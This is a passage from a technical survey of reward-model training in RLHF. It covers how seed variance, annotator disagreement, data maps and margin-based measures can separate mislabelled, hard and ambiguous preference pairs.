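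A later result in the follow-up suggests that the conflict may lie mostly in the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels of the lowest 10% of pairs, trained a reward model on the whole dataset and used it to train an assistant. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred this assistant 66 times and one trained the usual way 10 times. On 100 helpfulness prompts, it preferred each assistant 20 times. The researchers suggest that the labels for harmful prompts are especially noisy, but a conflict between two standards of good behaviour would look much the same.

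The circularity matters less for the 20–40% range. If many of these labels reflected a consistent minority view, a model trained on them should have done worse than chance. Its accuracy was near 50%, which means the new model learned almost nothing from about 15,000 pairs that generalized to other pairs. The labels may have been close to random, or the differences between the responses may have been too subtle for a 7-billion-parameter model to learn from that many examples.

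Lin and colleagues left out the close calls and trained reward models only on the pairs with the largest absolute margins. They then used the reward models to train assistants, and had GPT-4 compare the assistants' answers with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins | Share of pairs kept in the largest-margin set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
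| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The table shows the win rate for both kinds of subset at the best of several sizes. This favors the subsets over the full dataset, so the random subset is the fairer comparison. Selecting large margins still beat random selection by about 6 to 10 points.

This result partly conflicts with the ten-model study. Sorting by absolute margin keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response much higher, and Wang and colleagues found those pairs harmful. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on large-margin subsets were also about as accurate as those trained on random subsets. The large-margin models mainly predicted preferences with more confidence. Bigger differences in reward may have helped the assistants learn, even though the reward models ranked responses no better.

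Close calls can also be worth keeping if their labels are reliable. *RightDiff* (2026) trains generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before choosing a response. It first keeps only the pairs on which a much larger language model's choice matches the original label. It then has the partly trained reward model judge pairs eight times each, and selects for reinforcement learning 5,000 pairs that the model got right between two and six times. These are close calls for that reward model, as measured by repeated answers rather than different seeds. But the larger model has already agreed with their labels, so they are more likely to be hard than ambiguous.

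### How far do the results carry over?

The U-shaped curve describes pairs that the ten models had trained on. However, Wang and colleagues report that they trained on the preference data for only one epoch (a single pass) and that accuracy on the training and validation sets stayed almost level during that epoch, so the models had memorised few individual labels. With more epochs, training accuracy kept improving while validation accuracy did not. The same analysis after three epochs would therefore probably give more pairs a positive margin because the models had memorised their labels.

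These ten models differed only in data order, so models that also begin with different random output layers may disagree more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and had no clean set of human preferences to check against.

Newer evidence is less direct. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests the stability of reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using five runs with different seeds and five with the same seed. The researchers scored all ten on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose six categories include Ties, which tests how models handle similar answers.

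| RewardBench 2 category | Standard deviation, different seeds | Standard deviation, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Runs with the same seed still differ slightly, because computations spread over several processors do not always round numbers the same way. Changing the seed has a much larger effect, especially on Ties, where the variation is twice as large as in any other category. The average score varies much less, since gains in one category offset losses in another.

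The Ties result is consistent with seeds mattering most on close calls, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* interprets it as sensitivity in resolving subtle differences. But benchmark scores do not show how many individual rankings changed or how large the margins were. Scores also tend to vary more in categories with fewer questions.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the spread of margins on pairs outside the training data, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. But they did not break the spread down by mean margin, so their results cannot confirm or rule out a U-shape.

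Their training method may also have exaggerated the spread. They trained one complete reward model, added nine new output layers beside the original one, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten layers for about 2,060 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001, their optimiser can move each weight by at most roughly 0.02 in that many steps, which is often about the size of the random starting weights in a layer of this width. Much of the variation between the members could therefore come from their random starting weights, and longer training might have removed it.

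Whether a pair is a close call also depends on which model scores it. *Less is More* (2025) compared two reward models with similar benchmark performance. Their margins were strongly correlated overall, but the two responses that one model scored furthest apart, out of several candidates, sometimes had a margin near zero under the other. Some of this is expected, because picking the largest of many margins favours those that the first model has overestimated. To address this, the paper gives a pair low priority if its margin is small under any one source.

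## Do reward models disagree where human annotators disagree?

Current evidence suggests that reward models do not reliably disagree where people do. Ordinary reward models are about as confident on pairs where annotators disagree as on pairs where they agree. Models that differ only in random seed probably prefer the same response in many pairs that divide annotators. Most of this evidence comes from single reward models, so applying it to ensembles is an inference.

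### What an ideal reward model would do

On the earlier question about a friend's cheating partner, six in ten annotators chose the response that says to tell her. Let $v$ be the share of annotators who choose the first response in a pair. A reward model that trains on all of their votes and gives the pair a margin $d$ has an average loss of

$$-v\log\sigma(d) - (1-v)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This is lowest when the preference probability equals the vote share, $\sigma(d) = v$, so the best margin is

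$$d = \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

When annotators split evenly, the best margin is zero, and small seed effects decide which response wins. The table shows how quickly that changes as the vote becomes less even. It assumes the members' margins are normally distributed around the best margin with a standard deviation of 0.25, close to the spread on the running-routine pair in the ten-model study.

| Share choosing the first response | Best margin | Chance that two annotators conflict | Chance that two members conflict |
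|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 10% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 38% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 18% | almost 0 |

Each reward model estimates the same number, the share of people who prefer the first response, so models that estimate it well would conflict much less often than people do. Models trained with different seeds should conflict often only on pairs where people split almost evenly.

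### What one label per pair leaves out

Most preference datasets record one label per pair, so the label on the cheating question looks the same as the label on a pair with a unanimous vote. In principle this need not matter. If a dataset held thousands of similar questions and 60% of the labels favoured telling the friend, minimising the average loss would move the margin towards 0.41, as training on vote shares would.

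A reward model has to work out which pairs are similar, and it can get this wrong. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Annotators split over how much detail they wanted. Suppose the longer response won 80% of all comparisons in the training data. A reward model that learned to favour length might then give the long answer a margin of about 1.4, despite the split. Models trained with other seeds would probably learn the same rule, because it fits the dataset as a whole.

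Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank* that choices alone give little information about how strong a preference is when each comparison appears only once, as it usually does in RLHF.

Collecting several votes does not help if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer response, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time. The reward margin that best fits the labels therefore rises from 0.41 to 0.77. A 3–2 vote also becomes indistinguishable from a 5–0 vote.

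### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and released the individual annotations, previously public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two ratings gives a preference.

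The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 are contested. Based on a reading of 100 contested pairs from each dataset, the paper sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

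| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses interpret the prompt differently | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
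| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The categories involve some judgment. Three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed on the exact set of causes with a kappa just below 0.6. But the broad pattern is clear enough, and errors explain only a minority of the splits. Even those splits may not come from careless labelling, since annotators may differ in whether they notice a false statement or how much they mind it.

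Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets. They are also visible in every response, so a reward model can easily learn a general rule from them.

### Margins on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct either on the majority label for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it preferred, on about 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

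| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

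On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered its confidence on both kinds by nearly the same amount. The model had learned that people often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree about. With four annotators, one vote against the majority means at most three of the four chose the winner, so a probability of 0.66 is reasonable for a contested pair but much too low for a pair on which nobody opposed the winner.

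The HelpSteer2 models differed slightly between the two kinds of pairs, with 0.722 on contested pairs and 0.751 on agreed ones. The effect was larger for a second kind of reward model, which predicts the 1–5 ratings directly. When it was trained on all the ratings, its average score gap was 15% smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones. So the claim that reward models treat contested and agreed pairs alike holds better for MultiPref than for HelpSteer2.

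The row for ties shows that all four models were least confident where most annotators saw no difference between the responses. A small margin may therefore be a better sign that people are indifferent than that they hold opposing views, and developers need to handle these two situations differently.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether small margins could identify contested pairs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, with Skywork (27 billion parameters) at 0.494 and Nemotron (70 billion) at 0.400.

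Some of this failure comes from noise in the votes. If 80% of all potential annotators would choose the first response, four picked at random will still split 59% of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, four will be unanimous one time in eight. This noise pulls the AUROC towards 0.5, but a strong relationship between margins and vote shares should still have kept it above 0.5.

The result means that an ensemble's members can all be confident about a pair on which human annotators disagree. A probability of 0.798 corresponds to a margin of about 1.4, and with a seed-to-seed spread of 0.25, two members would almost never prefer different responses at that margin. Some contested pairs must have margins closer to zero than the average, and seeds will sometimes disagree on those. But if contested pairs are no more likely than agreed ones to have small margins, seeds should not disagree on them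 more often, unless the spread between seeds is wider on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues used single models, so their results cannot show whether the spread is wider.

### Learning from agreed pairs and judging contested ones

Reward models may be confident on contested pairs because they learn mostly from pairs on which people agree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested what reward models learn from each kind of pair. They used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and some comparisons had many votes. The vote on two summaries of a post about a road trip was tied 11–11, while the vote on another pair was 22–0.

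A 13-billion-parameter T5 model was trained separately on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, which were chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a balanced range of agreement, or at random. Each trained model was tested on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy. The low-agreement set was clearly the worst, and the model trained on it also improved more slowly.

The differences carried over to experts' ratings of news summaries. Scores from the best model trained on the balanced set had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the experts' ratings of relevance and 0.54 with their ratings of coherence. For the low-agreement set, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.13. Training on low-agreement comparisons alone left the model with little information about what makes a good summary. A model trained on a mixture probably learns its rules from the clearer comparisons and then applies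 them to contested ones, where far fewer annotators may agree with them.

Gooding and Mansoor explain low agreement mainly by how similar the two summaries are in quality, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to individual taste. Both explanations can be right for their own data. Researchers who compared pairs of summaries agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest kind, but agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed their choices. Discussion is unlikely to settle a difference in taste over recipes written as nonsense verse, the subject of one MultiPref prompt.

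*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) examines vote shares more directly. The researchers drew 25 pairs from each of six datasets and had three annotators guess how ten people would split on each pair. They compared the average guess with the preference probability from a popular public reward model. The correlation was 0.802 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several. The model's probability differed from the estimated share by an average of 16 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second.

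Part of that gap reflects unfamiliar data. Nearly all the prompts with one correct answer came from datasets the reward model had trained on, compared with about 60% of the others. On those datasets alone, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, but with only 106 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The shares are also three people's guesses rather than votes.

The correlation was 0.631 for paraphrases and 0.640 for distinguishable responses, and the average error was smaller for paraphrases. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that near-identical responses are a second weak spot. They do fit what Zhang and colleagues found for ties. Reward models seem to perform better when people see little difference between responses than when they see a difference and value it differently.

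### Testing the link directly

A short search found no study that correlates disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds with annotator vote shares on the same preference pairs, though one may exist. The nearest comparison is from image recognition, where *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares the votes of eight models with those of many human annotators. The correlation between the entropy of the models' votes and the entropy of the human votes was only 0.315. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the images, and the human votes on those images ranged from unanimous to deeply split.

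Reward models could behave differently, since people may disagree about advice for different reasons than they disagree about a blurred photograph. Still, the result shows that all eight models can agree even when human votes are split.

Most of the materials for a direct test already exist. MultiPref has four votes per pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on it with 30 seeds. However, each seed used a different split into training and test data, so the models differ in their training data as well as in fine-tuning randomness. Banerjee and colleagues measured their ten-member ensemble on benchmark pairs that mark one response as accepted but give no vote shares, so the ensemble's disagreement can't be compared with disagreement among annotators.

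A good test would compare contested and agreed pairs that have the same mean margin. Otherwise, seeds might disagree more on contested pairs only because those pairs more often have small margins. The test would need to compare both which response people and models prefer and how much they disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that vote shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance. If 80% of people chose the first response and 80% of the models chose the second, comparing variances would show a perfect match.

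Human disagreement may also depend on the annotation format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students annotate 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset twice, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing between the two. The same students saw the same pairs both times, but the amount of disagreement on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Chance must account for some of this, because each pair had only two annotators. But few pairs seem to be contested regardless of format, and a reward model that receives only the text has no information about which format was used.

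### Making models differ as people do

Disagreement among ensemble members can come closer to human disagreement when each member learns from a different annotator's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tested this on text classification and found that the variance of the members' predictions tracked human disagreement better than two standard uncertainty estimates from a single model did. These members differed because the annotators differed, whereas members trained on the same labels with different random seeds differ only because of the seeds.

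Preference datasets often lack annotator identities, or have too few labels from each person to train on. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs only the vote shares. Their goal is an ensemble in which the share of members ranking the first response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If member $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights add up to 1, the ensemble's share is

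$$\hat v = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

where the term in bold is 1 if member $j$ scores the first response higher and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to the extent that the average of $(\hat v - v)^2$ is small.

Pairwise calibration is a different goal from accurate preference probabilities. On the cheating question, ideal members with different seeds would each correctly output about 0.6. But about 95% of them would rank the first response higher, so $\hat v$ would be 0.95 instead of 0.6. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble would have 60% of its weight on members that rank telling the friend higher and 40% on members that don't.

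Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can achieve a low average squared error. The number of members needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Similarly, in an opinion poll, the share of a random sample of $k$ people who hold a view estimates the population's share with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 people are enough for a squared error of 0.01.

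The ensemble's members train one after another. The first learns from the vote shares. Each later member trains on the human share minus the current ensemble's share, and the procedure then recalculates all the weights. If the first member favours telling the friend, the ensemble's share is 1. The human share is 0.6, so the difference is −0.4, which pushes the second member towards the opposite ranking.

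One study tested ensembles of up to eight members, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on four datasets, one of which (PersonalLLM) uses scores from other models in place of human votes. It compared the ensembles with a hypothetical single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. That model predicts that either all or none of the annotators prefer a given response, so it has some error wherever they split. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators choose the majority option, so the model's average squared error must be at least $0.37^2$, or about 0.14. On all four datasets, an ensemble needed only two to four members to beat it on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six.

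If all members of an ensemble make the same choice, the ensemble has the same limit as a single model, however many seeds it includes. Halpern and colleagues' result therefore suggests that seed variation is a poor substitute for training on vote shares, although they compare against the theoretical limit rather than a seed-only ensemble.

In a pairwise-calibrated ensemble, a split between members is supposed to represent a difference in human preferences, so it is no longer a sign that the models lack knowledge. The members also don't represent identifiable groups of people, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares.

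### Predicting the split with one model

A single reward model can also learn to predict how much people will disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues train a model that gives each response one score, and they use annotator agreement to teach it which pairs should have larger score margins, with higher agreement meaning a larger margin. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over a standard Bradley-Terry model, averaged over 30 seeds. Using annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. If the training works as intended on new pairs, models trained with different seeds should also disagree mostly on the pairs that divide annotators, but the benchmark score does not measure that.

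Other methods predict a range of rewards for each response. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to output a mean and a variance, and used them to match the annotators' votes, including ties. Its AUROC for finding contested pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary models. A version that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both models do better than chance, but they would still miss many contested pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a more flexible predicted distribution, which more often has several peaks when human ratings of a response disagree more.

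Learning a variance from comparisons alone runs into a mathematical problem. Suppose that opinions about response $i$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. The probability that a person prefers the first response is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the predicted vote split unchanged. A difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 60–40 split, and so does a difference of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons therefore cannot determine the size of the variance. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no variance to adjust, so training it on vote shares shrinks its margins, and it scores a contested pair much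 like a pair of equally good responses.

Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 50% chance of passing the higher one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

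The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. With threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares and 73.2% for a model that predicted a variance without the extra labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the method did slightly worse than the Bradley-Terry model, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

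The threshold labels came from a language model or another reward model, so some of the gain may come from the information about quality in those labels rather than from modeling human disagreement better. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, so a more direct test would be to compare the predicted variances with how much annotators differ on each response.

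## Can mislabelled and hard pairs be told apart from ambiguous ones?

A reward model's behaviour during training can show which labels to recheck, but usually not why they stand out. A wrong label, a minority preference and a pair too hard for the model can all produce similar behaviour. Disagreement between seeds is even less useful for finding wrong labels, because every model may confidently prefer the response that the wrong label marks as worse.

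### Data maps

The best-known method of this kind comes from text classification. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four datasets for five or six epochs each. After every epoch they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label. If $p_e$ is that probability after epoch $e$ and there are $E$ epochs, the example's position on a data map is

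$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \text{mean})^2}$$

Most examples have a high mean and a low spread, and the paper calls them easy to learn. Examples with a low mean and a low spread are hard to learn, because the model's predictions consistently contradict their labels. The paper calls examples with a high spread ambiguous.

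"Ambiguous" here describes only how a model behaves on an example during training. An example whose label gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 counts as ambiguous even if everyone would give the same answer. Neither of the two birthday poems from earlier is better, but if a model gave their label a probability of 0.5 after every epoch, the pair would have a spread of zero and fall in none of the three regions.

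### What the regions contain

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models, each on a third of the data chosen in a different way. The table shows accuracy for WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. The second test uses similar questions from an older, separate collection.

| Training examples | WinoGrande validation set | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
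| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest mean | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest spread | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models learned little from the easiest examples but still needed some of them. Training on only the 17% of examples with the highest spread reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing a tenth of that set with easy examples made training work again.

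Which region helps most depends on the task and on the quality of the labels. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that hard-to-learn examples were the most useful on tests of whether a model can recombine familiar parts in new ways. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels carefully, so its hard examples were mostly labelled correctly. In the ten-model study of human preferences, a reward model trained on the pairs whose labels most strongly contradicted the models' predictions did worse than chance.

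To test whether a data map can find wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model. The means of the altered examples fell, and some of their spreads rose. A simple classifier that used only the mean separated altered from unaltered examples perfectly on a balanced test set. A classifier that used only the spread scored 70% on F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms.

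This was a favourable test, because all the altered labels came from the easy region. On the original data, the classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers rechecked samples without seeing the labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. The flags are clearly informative, but the researchers counted mislabelled and ambiguous examples together.

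The same problem appears in human agreement on SNLI's development set, which has several annotations per example. Agreement was usually high where the mean was high and often low where the mean was low. Once the mean was known, the spread added little information about agreement. A low mean can therefore indicate either a wrong label or an example that people disagree on.

To check whether the spread captures the model's own uncertainty, Swayamdipta and colleagues left dropout on while making predictions, so that each prediction came from a slightly different network, and measured the mean and standard deviation over many predictions. The means from dropout and from the data map had a correlation of 0.45, and the spreads had a correlation of 0.39. These correlations may be modest partly because the model used for the data map had trained on the test examples and the dropout model had not.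 Either way, a correlation of 0.39 does not support the paper's claim that the spread captures exactly the model's uncertainty. Swayamdipta and colleagues did not test an ensemble.

### Mapping preference pairs

A data map of preference pairs takes four steps:

1. Train a reward model and save copies at regular intervals. Most reward models train for a single epoch, so the copies have to come from within it.
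2. Use each copy to calculate the pair's margin.
3. Convert each margin to a preference probability with the logistic function.
4. Take the mean and standard deviation of those probabilities.

For example, if four copies give a pair margins of −0.4, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.57, 0.77 and 0.88. The mean is 0.66 and the spread is 0.18.

Including the earliest copies can give easy pairs a large spread. The new output layer starts from random weights, so most pairs start with a probability near 0.5, even an easy pair that quickly rises to 0.98. Swayamdipta and colleagues advise leaving out the first few steps for this reason. Training on a pair also raises the probability of its label, so how that probability changes during training depends on when the pair came up in the data. Training on one half of the dataset and mapping the other half avoids this.

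Reversing the label of a pair outside the training data turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$, so the mean becomes one minus the mean and the spread stays the same. A pair with a mean of 0.96 and a spread of 0.02 would, with the wrong label, have a mean of 0.04 and the same spread. The spread of a held-out pair therefore doesn't indicate which response the label should name. In the WinoGrande experiment the spread did help a little, probably because the model had trained on the reversed labels.

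A related method uses margins directly. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) takes the score of an example's recorded label, subtracts the highest score of any other label and averages the result over the epochs. For a preference pair, which has only two possible labels, this is the average labelled margin:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big[r_e(x,y_c) - r_e(x,y_r)\big]$$

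Wrongly labelled examples should have low average margins. To choose a cut-off, the method adds fake examples that behave like mislabelled ones and flags any real example that scores about as low. With preference data, a developer could create the fake examples by reversing the labels of a random sample of pairs, although some of those labels would already have been wrong. The average margin, like the standard deviation of margins, is sensitive to differences in scale between models.

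A brief search found no study that applies this method, or a data map built from training copies, to preference pairs. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of a data map but plot the average and variance of the scores that different responses to the same prompt receive. With two responses, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by the size of the margin. Their map therefore shows whether a low-margin pair contains two good responses or two bad ones, but not how training went.

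The distinction can matter when training an assistant. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the third of a dataset whose scores had a high average and low variance. The model won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, compared with 17.5% for a model trained on the whole dataset and 4.2% for one trained on the high-variance third. These results come from the most favourable combination of model and training method. On a second dataset, which had human labels, results for all the training sets were within a point of each other.

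### Spread over training and spread over seeds

A large spread over one training run means that the model changed its prediction during the run. A large spread over seeds means that random choices still affect the final prediction. Three invented pairs show how the two spreads can differ. The examples use five seeds, five copies of the model from each run, and labels that the models did not train on.

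In the first pair, a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The chosen response gives the correct year, 1989, and the rejected one gives 1991 after three polished paragraphs. All five models first favour the longer response and then learn to favour the correct one, so in each run the label's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, then stays at 0.9.

In the second, a user wants a thank-you note for a colleague, and one response is funny while the other is formal. The five models' preferences stabilize early, but at different values (0.25, 0.75, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5).

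The third pair is the soft-egg example from earlier, in which the annotator clicked the forty-minute answer instead of the six-minute one. The models have learned enough from other cooking questions to give this label a probability of 0.04 throughout.

| Pair | Mean probability over one run | Spread over one run | Spread over seeds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Wall | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Thank-you note | 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the seed | 0 | 0.20 |
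| Soft egg | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

A data map from a single run would not show the split over the thank-you note, and an ensemble would not show the change of direction on the Berlin Wall pair. Only the mean would reveal the wrong label on the soft-egg pair, because both spreads would be as low as for an easy pair with a correct label. The study-tips pair from the ten-model study is a real example of this, since all ten models rejected its label by a wide margin.

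Repeatedly training on a wrong label would eventually make the pattern less clear, because a model may memorise the label, which increases the spread over that run. If some seeds memorise it sooner than others, the spread across seeds grows too.

### Does difficulty persist across runs?

If the same pairs are hard in every run, the random seed can't be the cause. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether the same pairs are hard in every run using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO-trained model still has an implicit reward for each response, proportional to the increase in the response's log-probability during training. The difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair serves as a margin.

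For each of 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models, they recorded the first training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. They used four base models and ten runs per base model, varying the random seed and the part of the data used in each run. Some pairs were learned almost at once and others only after more than 900 steps, but the order was highly consistent from run to run.

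Checking every training step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues also measured each held-out pair's loss at the end of training, averaged over several runs. This loss correlated with the average learning step at between 0.92 and 0.94 for all four base models. Data maps are also fairly stable across seeds, though individual examples can still move. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found an average correlation of at least 0.75 between five seeds for both the mean and the spread.

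Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the pair, given a particular model and dataset, but it also depends on model size. When Gao and colleagues sorted a smaller dataset from easy to hard, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. These results come from DPO, so the difficulty order may be less stable for separately trained reward models.

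Studies define "hard" pairs differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) calls a pair difficult if a language model gave its two responses similar ratings. Gao and colleagues compared rating gaps of this kind with their own measure and found that easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

Their learning-step measure also counts some ambiguous pairs as hard. The best margin on a pair that splits people 55 to 45 is only 0.20, so even a perfect model would never pass the threshold of 0.4, and the pair would be counted as hard. The loss separates these cases better. It is 0.69 when a model scores both responses equally, and an average far above that requires at least some of the models to score the rejected response higher.

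### Are hard pairs mislabelled?

Training on the hardest pairs made assistants worse. To test whether many of these pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the decline.

The result is evidence against most of those labels being wrong, but a large minority could be, because if 30% had been wrong, reversing all of them would have left 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels contradicted by a strong public reward model's scores gave small gains on UltraFeedback, raising one model's length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% and another's from 18.2% to 19.1%. However, this method could only correct errors that the public reward model detected.

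The hard region contains a mix of pairs. One of the three hardest in the smaller dataset comes from a request to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response does that, while the chosen one adds a long description of the route. Gao and colleagues consider this label wrong. In another of the three, the chosen response is a gushing answer about World Cup tickets and the rejected one is a plain "Yes". In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is the one written in a childish, excited style. The model had apparently learned to penalise that style, so a pair whose label favoured it looked like an easy pair with the label reversed.

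Pairs that were slightly less hard had correct labels but needed more skill. The prompt in one was to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and in another to translate from Japanese into Filipino. Removing such pairs can hurt performance. When Gao and colleagues trained a Mistral model on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9%. But its score on school mathematics problems fell to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after training on the full dataset. Part of that drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping the easiest 60% brought the mathematics score back to 28.6%.

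### Adding wrong labels on purpose

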